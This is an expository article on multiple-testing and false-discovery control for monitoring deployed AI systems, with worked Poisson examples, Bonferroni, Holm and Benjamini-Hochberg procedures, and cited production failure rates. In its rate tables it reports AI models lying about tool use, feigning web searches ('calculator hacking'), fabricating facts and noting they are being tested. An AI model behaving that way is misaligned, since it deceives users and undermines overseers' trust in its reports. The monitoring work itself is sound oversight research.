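# Multiple testing and false discovery control when monitoring AI systems across many failure categories and user segments

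## Why watching many categories and segments produces false alarms

Multiple testing is the branch of statistics that deals with running many hypothesis tests at once. Each test has a small chance of a false positive, so over hundreds of tests a few false positives are close to certain. Methods of false discovery control keep these errors within a stated limit, but usually miss some real effects as a result. Rosenblatt (2013), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates*, retells a story that the statistician John Tukey used from the 1950s on. A young psychologist gives 250 tests and is pleased to find that 11 of them separate his groups at the 0.05 level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would have produced 12.5 on average.

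A company that monitors a deployed AI system in detail tracks many kinds of failure in each language and product, so it runs hundreds or thousands of tests on a day's traffic. Some will come out positive by chance even if the system behaves exactly as it did yesterday. Engineers who investigate all of these soon stop trusting the alarms. If they raise the threshold until the alarms stop, they may miss a real failure that affects only Korean speakers in one product.

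### From traffic to counts

Nobody can read all the output of a system with millions of users, so companies rely mostly on graders, which are models or classifiers that label each output as showing a given failure or not. In *Wink* (2026), a paper on misbehaving coding agents, the developers calibrated a language-model classifier for each kind of misbehaviour, with complaints from real users as examples in the prompt. They ran all the classifiers on 10% of daily production traffic, about 8,000 agent sessions. Adding up the labels gives a count for each kind of misbehaviour.

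A single total for each failure category would hide differences between languages and products, so the company also splits the counts by language and product. Here, a stream is the series of counts for one combination of failure category, language and product, such as harassment in Spanish in the mobile app. A localized failure is a real rise in the failure rate in one or a few streams while the others stay unchanged.

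### An alarm as a hypothesis test

Suppose a stream normally shows ten failures a day and today shows seventeen. To judge whether the failure rate has risen, the company can use a hypothesis test to calculate how often a stream with an unchanged rate would reach at least seventeen by chance. The null hypothesis is that the stream's failure rate has not risen above its baseline, or above a tolerance that the company has set. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those seen. For seventeen failures against a baseline of ten, it is about 0.027. The company sets a cut-off in advance and raises an alarm whenever a p-value is at or below it.

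*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misinterpretations of p-values and related quantities, and two of its warnings matter to an engineer on call. First, a p-value is calculated by assuming that nothing is wrong, so a p-value of 0.027 does not mean there is a 2.7% chance that nothing is wrong. Second, the p-value also depends on every other assumption behind the test. A tiny p-value may come from a grader that began to label differently overnight, even though the model's outputs are no worse than before.

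A test can raise an alarm on a stream where nothing has gone wrong, which is a false alarm or false discovery (type I error), or it can miss a real failure (type II error). *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) applies these two errors to a monitor that scores a single output step by step. A threshold that lets the monitor flag unsafe text sooner also makes it flag more safe text. Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when there is a real failure of a given size. A test may have excellent power against a tenfold rise in the failure rate and almost none against a 20% rise.

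### How many failures, and how rare

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the scale of monitoring at OpenAI. The team wanted to forecast, before release, how often a new model would misbehave. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking labelled that reply for 20 failure categories. Eleven concern content, such as hate or unsafe assistance with self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonest or evasive conduct, such as "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts. In all, they analysed about 1.3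 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, some 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models.

Production rates differ greatly between categories. The table lists a selection of them per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. The last column shows the number of failures expected in 20,000 turns at the GPT-5.4 rate.

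| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Expected in 20,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 | 64 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 | 41 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 22 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 13 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 39.0 | 8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | 7 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Evaluation awareness, where the model remarks in its reasoning that someone is testing it, was the rarest category for GPT-5.4, occurring about 1/150 as often as fabricated facts. Extremism in the original GPT-5 was rarer still, at 0.1 per 100,000 messages. That is below the forecasting method's practical floor, which OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts at one in 200,000 messages, or 0.5 per 100,000.

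Most of these failures are rare enough that even a large sample contains only a handful of each, and such small counts vary a lot by chance. Real changes can also be large. The rates of lying about tools and of calculator hacking both roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, so a monitor that can detect a doubling or tripling can catch changes that occur in practice.

The rates are also averages over one product and exclude ChatGPT Enterprise, the Codex coding agent and traffic from outside developers' software. A company that ran the same 20 graders separately on each product and language would have far more than 20 numbers to watch.

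### A running example

Suppose a company monitors 20 failure categories across 10 languages and 5 products, which makes 20 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 streams. Each of the 50 combinations of language and product supplies 20,000 turns a day, a million in all, and all 20 graders check every turn. To keep the arithmetic simple, every stream has the same known baseline of 50 failures per 100,000 turns, which is between GPT-5.4's rates for hate and for harassment. Each stream then averages 10 failures on a normal day.

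The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of rare and independent events in a fixed period. With a mean of 10, the probability of seeing k or more failures is

P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e⁻¹⁰ 10ʲ / j!, summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

This comes to 0.0143 for k = 18 and 0.0072 for k = 19. If the company tests each stream at the 0.01 level, it must therefore raise an alarm at 19 failures or more. (Counts are whole numbers, so the actual chance of a false alarm is 0.0072 and not the full 0.01.)

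For one stream, that is a strict standard, with a false alarm about every 139 days. A thousand streams produce about 7 false alarms a day (1,000 × 0.0072), even when nothing is wrong. The chance of a day with no false alarms is 0.9928^1000, or about 0.0007, so the chance of at least one is about 99.9%.

The average of 7 false alarms holds even if the streams are correlated. The 99.9% figure assumes they are independent, which is not quite true because one bad reply can count as a failure in several categories. In the coding-agent data from *Wink*, about 65% of the sessions with a failed tool call showed only that misbehaviour, so roughly a third also showed another kind. Such overlap makes false alarms cluster, so some days have fewer than independence would predict and others have many more, but the average doesn't change.

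The cut-off of 19 failures a day in a stream produces seven false alarms a day across all streams, yet it still misses many real increases on the day they happen. When the failure rate in a stream doubles, to an average of 20 a day, the count reaches 19 on only 62% of days. When the rate rises by half, the count reaches 19 on 18% of days, and when it triples, on about 99%. Raising the cut-off would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real increases.

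Watching only the 20 category totals would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also make problems confined to one segment hard to detect. Each category produces about 500 failures a day across all languages and products, with a standard deviation of 22. If a category's failures double in one segment, its total rises by only 10, which is too small to distinguish from normal daily variation.

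### Error rates for a whole family of tests

Statisticians call the set of tests that an error guarantee must cover a family. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the usual way to classify the tests in a family, by whether there is a real effect and whether the analyst declares one. The table below shows the average numbers for the running example on a day when the failure rate has doubled in 10 of the 1,000 streams.

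| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 7.1 false alarms (V) | 982.9 (U) | 990 |
| Failure rate doubled | 6.2 true alarms (S) | 3.8 missed failures (T) | 10 |
| Total | 13.3 (R) | 986.7 | 1,000 |

The company sees only the bottom row, so it knows that 13 streams raised an alarm but must investigate to find out which alarms were justified. Three error rates measure the false alarms in the top left cell, and much of the disagreement about monitoring is over which of these rates a company should control.

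The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false discovery in the family, P(V ≥ 1), so one false alarm counts the same as fifty.

The per-family error rate (PFER) is the expected number of false discoveries, E(V). For a small family of tests, it is close to the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false discovery, but the gap widens as the family grows. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) gives an example of 100 tests at the 0.05 level, where the FWER is 0.99 and the PFER is 5. Adding more tests can barely raise the FWER, which cannot exceed 1, but the PFER keeps rising with each test. A team that must investigate every alarm can use the PFER to estimate how many hours false alarms will take.

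The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false discoveries among all alarms, E(V/R), and it counts as zero when there are no alarms. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on how much is really wrong. If nothing is wrong, every alarm is false and, as Benjamini and Hochberg show, the FDR equals the FWER, which is 99.9% in the running example. If one stream's rate has doubled, the FDR is still about 91%, and if ten have doubled, it falls to a little over half. The cut-off is 19 failures in all three cases, but an alarm is more likely to be real when more streams have worsened.

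All three rates depend on which tests are counted as one family, and mathematics does not settle that. Rosenblatt discusses a geneticist who has run three related experiments and wonders whether to correct for errors within each or across all of them, then asks why not correct across the whole of science. A monitoring company faces the same question when it divides streams among teams. If five product teams each have a dashboard of 200 streams, each team sees about 1.4 false alarms a day, which may seem tolerable. If one safety team watches all five dashboards, it sees about 7 a day from the same tests.

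### What one more attribute does

Each new way of dividing users multiplies the number of streams. If the company in the example also separates four customer groups (free users, subscribers, businesses and outside developers), its 1,000 streams become 4,000. If it grades enough extra traffic to keep 20,000 turns in each stream, the false alarms rise in proportion, from about 7 a day to about 29.

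If it grades no more than before, each stream has only 5,000 turns and an average of 2.5 failures a day. The 0.01 level now requires 8 failures for an alarm. False alarms come to about 17 a day, fewer than 29 because the whole-number cut-off happens to be stricter here. But power collapses. A doubled failure rate sets off an alarm on 13% of days, against 62% before the split. The finer view was supposed to reveal localized failures, and on a single day's data it reveals fewer of them. (Adding a failure category is kinder, since a new grader can read the same turns and leaves the other streams as large as they were.)

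The same multiplication produces far more hypotheses in some other fields. Rosenblatt describes a study that paired about 400,000 genetic variants with some 30,000 locations in the brain, giving 12 billion hypotheses. AI monitoring involves far fewer, but adding a few more attributes, such as country, model version or conversation length, would increase the number of streams in the example from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

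### The argument for formal tests

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on experienced people to review charts without statistical tests when monitoring AI used in medicine. It cites a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan in only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. When clinicians do check, they mostly do so by hand and only occasionally, and they look at average performance, which can mask a decline in one group of patients.

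Dolin and colleagues propose turning each check into a test with a stated tolerance. If M₀ is the tool's performance score before deployment and M₁ its score afterwards, the null hypothesis is M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where τ is the largest clinically acceptable drop. Without a tolerance, a test of "no change" will, given enough data, flag differences too small to harm anyone. By fixing τ and the error level beforehand, the operator commits to what counts as a failure and how often it will accept a false alarm, and a regulator can check both. The paper also considers rival methods, including Bayesian change-point detection, which computes the probability that a shift has occurred. It objects that this method needs well-calibrated prior assumptions, which hospitals rarely have, and that it shows when a change happened but not where.

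The case is a good one for a single stream, but it doesn't fully carry over to chatbots and agents. Dolin and colleagues restrict themselves to predictive models, such as those that score a patient's risk, and state that their framework does not yet cover language models. Their hardest practical problem is also different, because true diagnoses are slow and expensive to obtain, while a company with graders has plenty of labels but has to worry about their quality. They give multiplicity one sentence, which recommends methods that control the FDR when many monitors run at the same time. Yet multiplicity causes the trouble in the running example, where each of the 1,000 tests has exactly the false alarm rate it was designed to have. Greenland and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that sorting results into significant and non-significant is unnecessary and often damaging in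 most scientific settings, and that the size of an effect, with its uncertainty, is more informative to a decision-maker.

People have proposed four approaches to these difficulties. The first is to keep the FWER low across all streams together, so that any alarm is a reason to act. The Bonferroni correction, for instance, does this by testing each of m hypotheses at level α/m. The second is to control the FDR, most often with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This catches more real failures but allows some false alarms, as long as they remain a small share of all alarms. The third is to test along the hierarchy that the streams already form, starting with whole categories or products and testing single streams only where the broader test finds something. The fourth is to stop correcting tests and instead estimate every stream's failure rate by partial pooling, which pulls each estimate toward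 the average of similar streams, most strongly where there is little data.

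## The case for strict correction

Strict correction keeps the familywise error rate (FWER) low, usually at 5%, across all the streams a company monitors. If nothing has gone wrong, at least 95% of days pass without an alarm. An engineer can therefore treat a single alarm as a reason to act, perhaps by rolling back a model, without first checking how many other streams have alarms.

Holm (1979) gave the reasoning for strict correction in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. A researcher can claim a positive result from a single test fairly safely, because a true null hypothesis would rarely have produced it. To claim every positive result from many tests as safely, the researcher has to keep the chance of even one false discovery small, however many of the null hypotheses are true.

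Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) gives a weaker assurance than controlling the FWER, and the difference matters when people pick from a list of results. *Hommel's Method for False Discovery Proportions* describes geneticists who choose a few genes from a list of discoveries for further study. If the FWER is at most 5%, they can be 95% confident that the whole list contains no false positives, and at least as confident about any selection from it. The FDR limits only the expected share of false positives over the whole list, so the genes they pick could include most of the false ones. Similarly, an engineer who handles only the Korean alarms could get most of the false alarms.

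The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), recommends strict correction when a trial measures several outcomes and success on any one would show that the drug works. Each extra outcome gives a useless drug another chance to pass. The same problem arises in monitoring if an alarm in any of 1,000 streams is enough to roll back a model, because each stream adds another chance of a false alarm.

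### The union bound and the Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to control the FWER follows from the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a company runs m tests with the same cut-off c, and m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Each of those m₀ tests has a probability of at most c of raising a false alarm, so

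FWER = P(at least one false alarm) ≤ m₀ × c.

The company doesn't know m₀, but it can't be larger than m. The Bonferroni correction sets c = α/m, so the bound becomes m₀α/m, which is at most α. The same bound also applies to the expected number of false alarms, so at α = 0.05 the company should see no more than one every 20 days on average.

The derivation doesn't require the tests to be independent. If two streams tend to raise false alarms on the same days, the sum counts those days twice, which can only make the bound too high. This is useful for a company whose graders all read the same replies. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) uses a correction that is valid under any dependence to certify settings for running a language model faster, because it scores every setting on the same prompts and the results are therefore strongly dependent.

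Assuming that the tests are independent would gain very little over Bonferroni. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) gives the exact cut-off for independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). For 1,000 streams and α = 0.05, this is 0.0000513, compared with 0.00005 for Bonferroni.

The derivation requires each test to be valid on its own, and very small p-value cut-offs are sensitive to errors in that assumption. In the running example, the Bonferroni threshold is 25 failures a day in a stream. If the company believed the streams averaged 10 failures a day when they actually averaged 12, it would get at least one false alarm on about half of all days.

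### Holm's step-down procedure

Holm found a way to raise more alarms with the same guarantee. His procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m. If it is no larger than that threshold, the company raises that alarm and compares the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

To see why this still controls the FWER, suppose again that m₀ null hypotheses are true. By the union bound, all of their p-values are above α/m₀ with probability at least 1 − α. Until the procedure rejects a true null hypothesis, all m₀ of them remain, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. If all of their p-values are above α/m₀, the procedure therefore never rejects any of them.

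Every threshold in the sequence is at least α/m, so Holm's procedure raises every alarm that Bonferroni would raise and sometimes others. The gain depends on the number of large effects. Holm gives an example with ten tests, in which four effects are too large to miss, two are moderate and four are absent. The probability of detecting both moderate effects is 0.439 with Bonferroni and 0.565 with his procedure.

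In monitoring, Holm's procedure usually raises no more alarms than Bonferroni. A count of 24 in the running example has a p-value of 0.00012, and Holm's threshold rises that far only after 584 other streams have raised alarms. With that many alarms, a more sensitive test would be of little use. Hemerik also found no gain in a dataset of house sales, where Bonferroni picked out 36 of 279 possible predictors of the price and Holm's procedure added none. Still, Holm's procedure takes almost no computation, and there is no reason to prefer plain Bonferroni for raising alarms unless the company also wants to limit the expected number of false alarms, which Holm's procedure does not guarantee to do.

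### What the strict rule catches

With 1,000 streams and α = 0.05, each p-value must be at or below 0.00005. A stream that averages 10 failures a day reaches 25 with probability 0.000047 and 24 with probability 0.00012, so an alarm needs 25 failures. False alarms fall from about 7 a day to one every three weeks.

Strict correction greatly reduces power. When a stream's failure rate doubles, its count reaches the corrected threshold of 25 on about 16% of days, compared with 62% for the uncorrected 0.01 level. If the doubling persists, the company waits about six days on average for the first alarm, instead of less than two. The loss of power is much smaller for larger increases. A tripled rate sets off an alarm on about 84% of days, compared with 99% without correction.

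On a day when ten streams have doubled, the strict rule raises an average of 1.6 true alarms and 0.05 false ones, compared with 6.2 true and 7.1 false without correction. So it misses most of the failures on the first day, but nearly all its alarms are real.

These alarms are nearly all real only because so much has gone wrong that day. As Hemerik points out, an FWER of 5% does not mean that a given alarm has a 95% chance of being correct. Suppose one stream doubles for a single day about once every ten days. The strict rule catches one of these failures every two months or so and raises a false alarm every three weeks, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false. The uncorrected rule is far worse, with about 99% of its alarms false, but an engineer using the strict rule should still look at the outputs before rolling anything back.

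### Statements about every category

Strict correction is also useful when a company publishes its failure rates. Suppose it gives an upper limit for each of the 20 categories, and each limit has a 95% chance of being high enough. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 limits hold is only 36%. A reader who takes the list as a promise about the whole system needs them all to hold. If each limit has a 99.75% chance of holding (1 − 0.05/20), the union bound guarantees at least a 95% chance that they all do.

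Strict correction raises the upper limits for totals only slightly. For a category with 500 failures in a million turns, it raises the 95% upper limit from 53.8 to 56.6 per 100,000. Bonferroni is still useful here because, as Holm noted, his own procedure can't narrow these limits.

A company might instead make a single claim, that every category is below its tolerance, and make it only if each category passes its own test. These tests need no correction to guard against false assurance. The FDA applies the same logic to drugs that must succeed on every outcome, since they have only one way to win approval. But a good product often fails at least one test. If two independent tests each have 80% power, both succeed only 64% of the time, and 20 such tests all succeed about 1% of the time.

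A day without alarms is weak evidence that nothing is failing, because the strict rule misses a doubled stream on 84% of days. To claim that nothing is wrong, the company needs a limit on how often the rule misses failures.

### The union bound applied to misses

Williams and colleagues set such a limit when they searched GPT-5.4's production traffic for kinds of misbehaviour outside their 20 categories. Their automated audit found no new type. The limit was how common a new type could be before the audit was very likely to have found it.

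They required a type to occur at least 10 times in the N ≈ 700,000 sampled items. If its true rate is θ, the number of occurrences K follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of falling short is

P(K < 10) = Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 9.

The team assumed that there were at most 10 new types and accepted a 5% total risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.05/10 = 0.005 for each. The detectable rate is the smallest θ for which the probability of fewer than 10 occurrences, P(K < 10), is at most 0.005. This rate is about 2.86 per 100,000, or an average of 20 occurrences in the sample. By the union bound, the probability that at least one type at or above this rate occurs fewer than 10 times is at most 10 × 0.005 = 5%.

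The result barely depends on the cap of 10 types. Allowing for 100 types would raise the detectable rate to 3.4 per 100,000, and allowing for 1,000 would raise it to 3.9. The claim that no new type occurs at or above the detectable rate doesn't need a cap. It is false only if at least one such type exists and the audit misses all of them, and the chance of missing all of them is no greater than the chance of missing any particular one. The team could therefore have claimed a detectable rate of 2.2 per 100,000 at the same 5% risk. The cap becomes necessary when an audit finds new types and the company wants to say that its list is complete.

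Much more depends on the other assumption, that the audit has perfect recall for any type with at least 10 occurrences. It must notice a pattern that nobody has described before, from as few as 10 examples among 700,000. If it recognizes only half of the occurrences and still needs 10 recognized ones, the detectable rate doubles to 5.7 per 100,000. If it recognizes one in ten, the rate is 29 per 100,000. The team's evidence on recall is that the audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which they describe as limited evidence from one relatively common behaviour. In the two later models, calculator hacking was about 4 and 12 times as common as the detectable rate, so finding it is only weak evidence that the audit would find types close to the threshold.

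The detectable rate is also an average over all the sampled traffic, which excluded some conversations, such as those with file attachments. If the traffic were split equally among 50 combinations of language and product, a new failure that occurred in only one of them would need a rate of 143 per 100,000 there to reach the threshold.

### More streams, weaker tests

The main objection to strict correction is that each new segment a company monitors lowers the cut-off for all the others. A company that starts monitoring Swahili, for example, makes its monitor less sensitive to failures in Korean. The FDA advises drug companies to limit the number of secondary outcomes for the same reason, because each addition can reduce the chance of demonstrating an effect on any of them.

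When the data are split by customer group with no extra grading, the monitor is very unlikely to detect a rise in failures in any one stream. For 4,000 streams that average 2.5 failures a day, the Bonferroni cut-off is 13 failures. A doubled failure rate sets off an alarm on 0.2% of days, down from 16%, and a tripled rate on 4%, down from 84%.

Most of this damage, however, comes from the smaller samples. If the company grades four times as much traffic, so that each stream still averages 10 failures, the cut-off rises only from 25 to 27, and the strict rule catches a doubling on 8% of days and a tripling on 73%. Even with 100,000 streams of this size, the cut-off would be 30. The probability of a high count falls so quickly as the count rises that raising the cut-off by a few failures offsets a hundredfold increase in tests. The objection is therefore strongest against a company that keeps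 dividing the same data, and any other method would also perform poorly on streams that small.

### Smaller families and correlated streams

One reply is to correct within smaller families. The table shows the running example with one family for the whole company, one for each of the 5 products, and one for each of the 20 failure categories. Each family has its own 5% limit.

| Families | Failures needed | False alarms a day | Doubled rate caught | Tripled rate caught |
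|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1,000 streams | 25 | 0.05 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 of 200 streams | 24 | 0.12 | 21% | 89% |
| 20 of 50 streams | 22 | 0.70 | 36% | 95% |
| No correction (0.01 level) | 19 | 7 | 62% | 99% |

Splitting the tests into twenty families more than doubles the chance of catching a doubled failure rate, but it produces two false alarms every three days across the company. This makes sense if a different team handles each category and acts only on its own alarms, but it doesn't help a central safety team that must respond to all of them. The company also has to define the families in advance, because otherwise it could always choose one small enough to make a favoured result statistically significant.

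The FDA exempts exploratory outcomes from correction because companies generally don't use them to support conclusions. A company monitoring an AI system could likewise shrink its family of tests by reserving strict correction for the most serious failure categories and using the rest only to suggest where to look. It could also divide α unequally between streams.

A milder rule limits the probability of k or more false alarms, where ordinary FWER control has k = 1. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* gives a procedure that does this under any dependence, and argues that it keeps some control over the actual number of false discoveries, which can vary widely when only the FDR is controlled. The simplest version tests each stream at level kα/m. With k = 5, this lowers the cut-off in the running example by only one failure, to 24. The cut-off stays this high because the procedure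 has to allow for any dependence. If the company knew that its streams were independent, it could use a cut-off of 21 and still have less than a 5% chance of five or more false alarms in a day.

The remaining reply is to use the correlation between streams. False alarms in correlated streams cluster, so the true FWER is lower than the union bound. *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures (2022)* proves an extreme case of this, in which the FWER of Holm's procedure on correlated, normally distributed test statistics falls towards zero as the number of tests grows, far below the chosen level.

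The maxT method recovers some of that lost power. It resamples the data many times as if the null hypotheses were true, keeping the correlations, and records the largest test statistic each time. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. In a dataset on riboflavin production, Hemerik found 74 effects with maxT and 53 with Holm's procedure. A monitoring company could do something similar by recording the highest count in any stream on each past day when nothing was wrong. Keeping each day's counts together preserves their correlation.

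How much this helps depends on how strong the correlation is. If the streams in the running example are independent, the highest count reaches 24 on about 11% of days, so the cut-off has to stay at 25. The cut-off could drop to 24 only if the correlation were strong enough for the 1,000 streams to produce maxima like those of about 430 independent ones. Even then, the monitor would miss a doubled rate on 79% of days.

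## The case for limiting the share of false alarms

A team that works through a list of alarms every morning can tolerate a few false ones if most are real. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) limits the expected share of alarms that are false, so it allows more false alarms on days with many true ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg argued that the harm from a false discovery usually depends on how many discoveries come with it. One false alarm wastes half the team's morning if there are two alarms, but very little of it if there are twenty. They agreed that strict correction is right when a single error would probably spoil the overall conclusion. They thought it too strict for screening, such as when chemists test many compounds for possible drugs and a second round of tests eliminates the false leads. They also thought it too strict when doctors compare two treatments in many subgroups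 of patients and make a separate recommendation for each subgroup. Monitoring resembles both cases, since the streams are subgroups and the engineer who reads the flagged replies does the second round of testing.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the FDR in practical terms as the share of investigation effort that is wasted. In its demonstration on a public dataset, with the FDR limited to 20%, the detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. A doubled failure rate in one small stream is harder to detect than those anomalies evidently were.

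### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with a threshold of kq/m, where q is the chosen limit on the FDR. It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then raises an alarm on that stream and on every stream with a smaller p-value. Here are ten invented p-values with q = 0.10, so the threshold is 0.01 × k.

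| Rank k | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.52 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | no | no |

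The fifth p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so BH raises five alarms. The third stream gets an alarm even though its p-value, 0.034, is above its threshold. Bonferroni and Holm, also set at 10%, would each raise only two alarms.

The thresholds rise because BH limits the estimated share of alarms that are false, so each further alarm allows a slightly looser cut-off. If the company tests m streams with a cut-off of t, it should expect at most m × t false alarms. If R streams raise alarms, m × t / R is a cautious estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg show that BH picks the cut-off that gives the most alarms while keeping this estimate at or below q. In the table, a cut-off of 0.05 gives at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 expected false alarms among five alarms, so the estimate is 0.5 / 5 = 10%.

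A stream's alarm can therefore depend on what happens in other streams. Suppose the two smallest p-values had been 0.60 and 0.80 instead. The smallest would then be 0.034, above its threshold of 0.01, and the next two would also exceed theirs. BH would raise no alarms, although the data in those three streams are the same as before.

For independent tests, a short argument shows why the FDR stays below q. Take one stream where nothing is wrong, and let R* be the number of alarms BH would raise if that stream's p-value were zero. BH raises an alarm on the stream exactly when its p-value is at or below R*q/m, and the total number of alarms is then R*. This happens with probability at most R*q/m, and when it does, the false alarm adds 1/R* to the false share. The stream's average contribution is therefore at most

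(1/R*) × (R*q/m) = q/m.

If m₀ of the streams have nothing wrong, the FDR is at most m₀q/m, which is no more than q.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied the procedure to a trial of two heart attack treatments that compared 15 cardiac and other events. The original report claimed lower mortality based on a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni at 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.0033 and supports only three differences, none of them in mortality. BH at 5% supports four, including mortality. Mortality had the fourth smallest p-value, for which the BH threshold is 0.013. In their simulations, the advantage of BH grew with the number of real effects. With 32 tests, all with real effects, average power rose from 0.42 under Bonferroni to 0.65 under BH. With four tests, two of them with real effects, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.70.

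### Broad failures and lone ones

In the running example, with 1,000 streams and q = 0.10, a stream can raise an alarm on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0001. That takes 25 failures, the same as under Bonferroni, because 24 failures just miss the threshold even though it is twice Bonferroni's. The cut-off drops to 24 failures once two streams have at least 24, to 23 once three have at least 23, and to 22 once seven have at least 22. It drops to 21 once 16 streams have at least 21, and to 20 once 35 have at least 20.

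The table shows what happens when the failure rate doubles in several streams on the same day, assuming independence. Bonferroni catches 16% of the doubled streams in every row, with about 0.05 false alarms a day.

| Streams doubled | Usual cut-off | Doubled streams caught | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 17% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 23 | 28% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 22 | 34% | 6.9 | 0.7 |
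| 100 | 20 | 56% | 56 | 4.3 |

With 20 doubled streams, BH catches more than twice as many. A fixed cut-off of 22 would catch 36% of them. BH catches slightly fewer because too few streams reach 22 on about three days in ten.

BH is barely better than Bonferroni at detecting a lone failure, the kind that splitting the traffic was meant to reveal. If harassment doubles only among Korean users of one product, BH detects the increase on 17% of days and Bonferroni on 16%.

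BH is most valuable when many small failures occur at once in different categories. If the 20 doubled streams are spread over 20 categories, each category's daily total rises by only 10, which is too little to notice. If they all belong to one category, its total rises from 500 to 700, about nine standard deviations, and anyone watching the totals will see it. BH then helps mainly to identify which languages and products are affected.

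### Certifying and flagging

A company can control different error rates for different kinds of claims about its streams. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish between certifying a group, which means stating that a model performs adequately for it, and flagging a group, which means stating that it does not. They require that, with high probability, every certificate is correct. For flags they require only FDR control, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate and expect the model to perform adequately for most groups.

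They tested both methods on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people. To flag groups, they divided people by race, sex and age and audited every combination, 58 groups in all (the paper elsewhere gives 48). They tested whether each group's false positive rate, the share of people rated high-risk among those who did not go on to reoffend, was more than five percentage points above the average. With the FDR limited to 10%, BH flagged nearly every group under the age of 25. It traced the already well-known high false positive rate among African-American defendants to the younger ones, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would have missed.

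Many of these groups overlap. For example, women under 25 are also counted in the group of all women. Cherian and Candès prove that, in large samples, BH still keeps the FDR within its limit for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no and the auditor knows the comparison value beforehand. In experiments with census data, the actual FDR was well below the 10% limit because most groups were well within the tolerance, which made them much less likely to be falsely flagged than groups at its edge. A monitor that sets a tolerance above each stream's normal rate would gain the same extra protection.

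This division suggests that a monitoring company should use strict correction for published failure rates and BH for internal alarms. The case for BH depends on a flag only starting an investigation. If an alarm automatically rolls back the model for millions of users, a false flag does more harm than an unnecessary investigation would.

### When the streams are correlated

The proof for BH above assumes that an unaffected stream's p-value carries no information about the number of other alarms. Streams that share replies and graders will often violate this assumption.

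Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, showed that the limit m₀q/m also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher count in an unaffected stream must never make high counts in the other streams less likely. Their result covers whole-number data such as failure counts. For normally distributed statistics tested only for a rise, the condition holds if no unaffected stream is negatively correlated with any other stream. The condition is plausible for most monitoring, but it would fail if two categories covered the same replies and a grader that put more of them in one category put fewer in the other.

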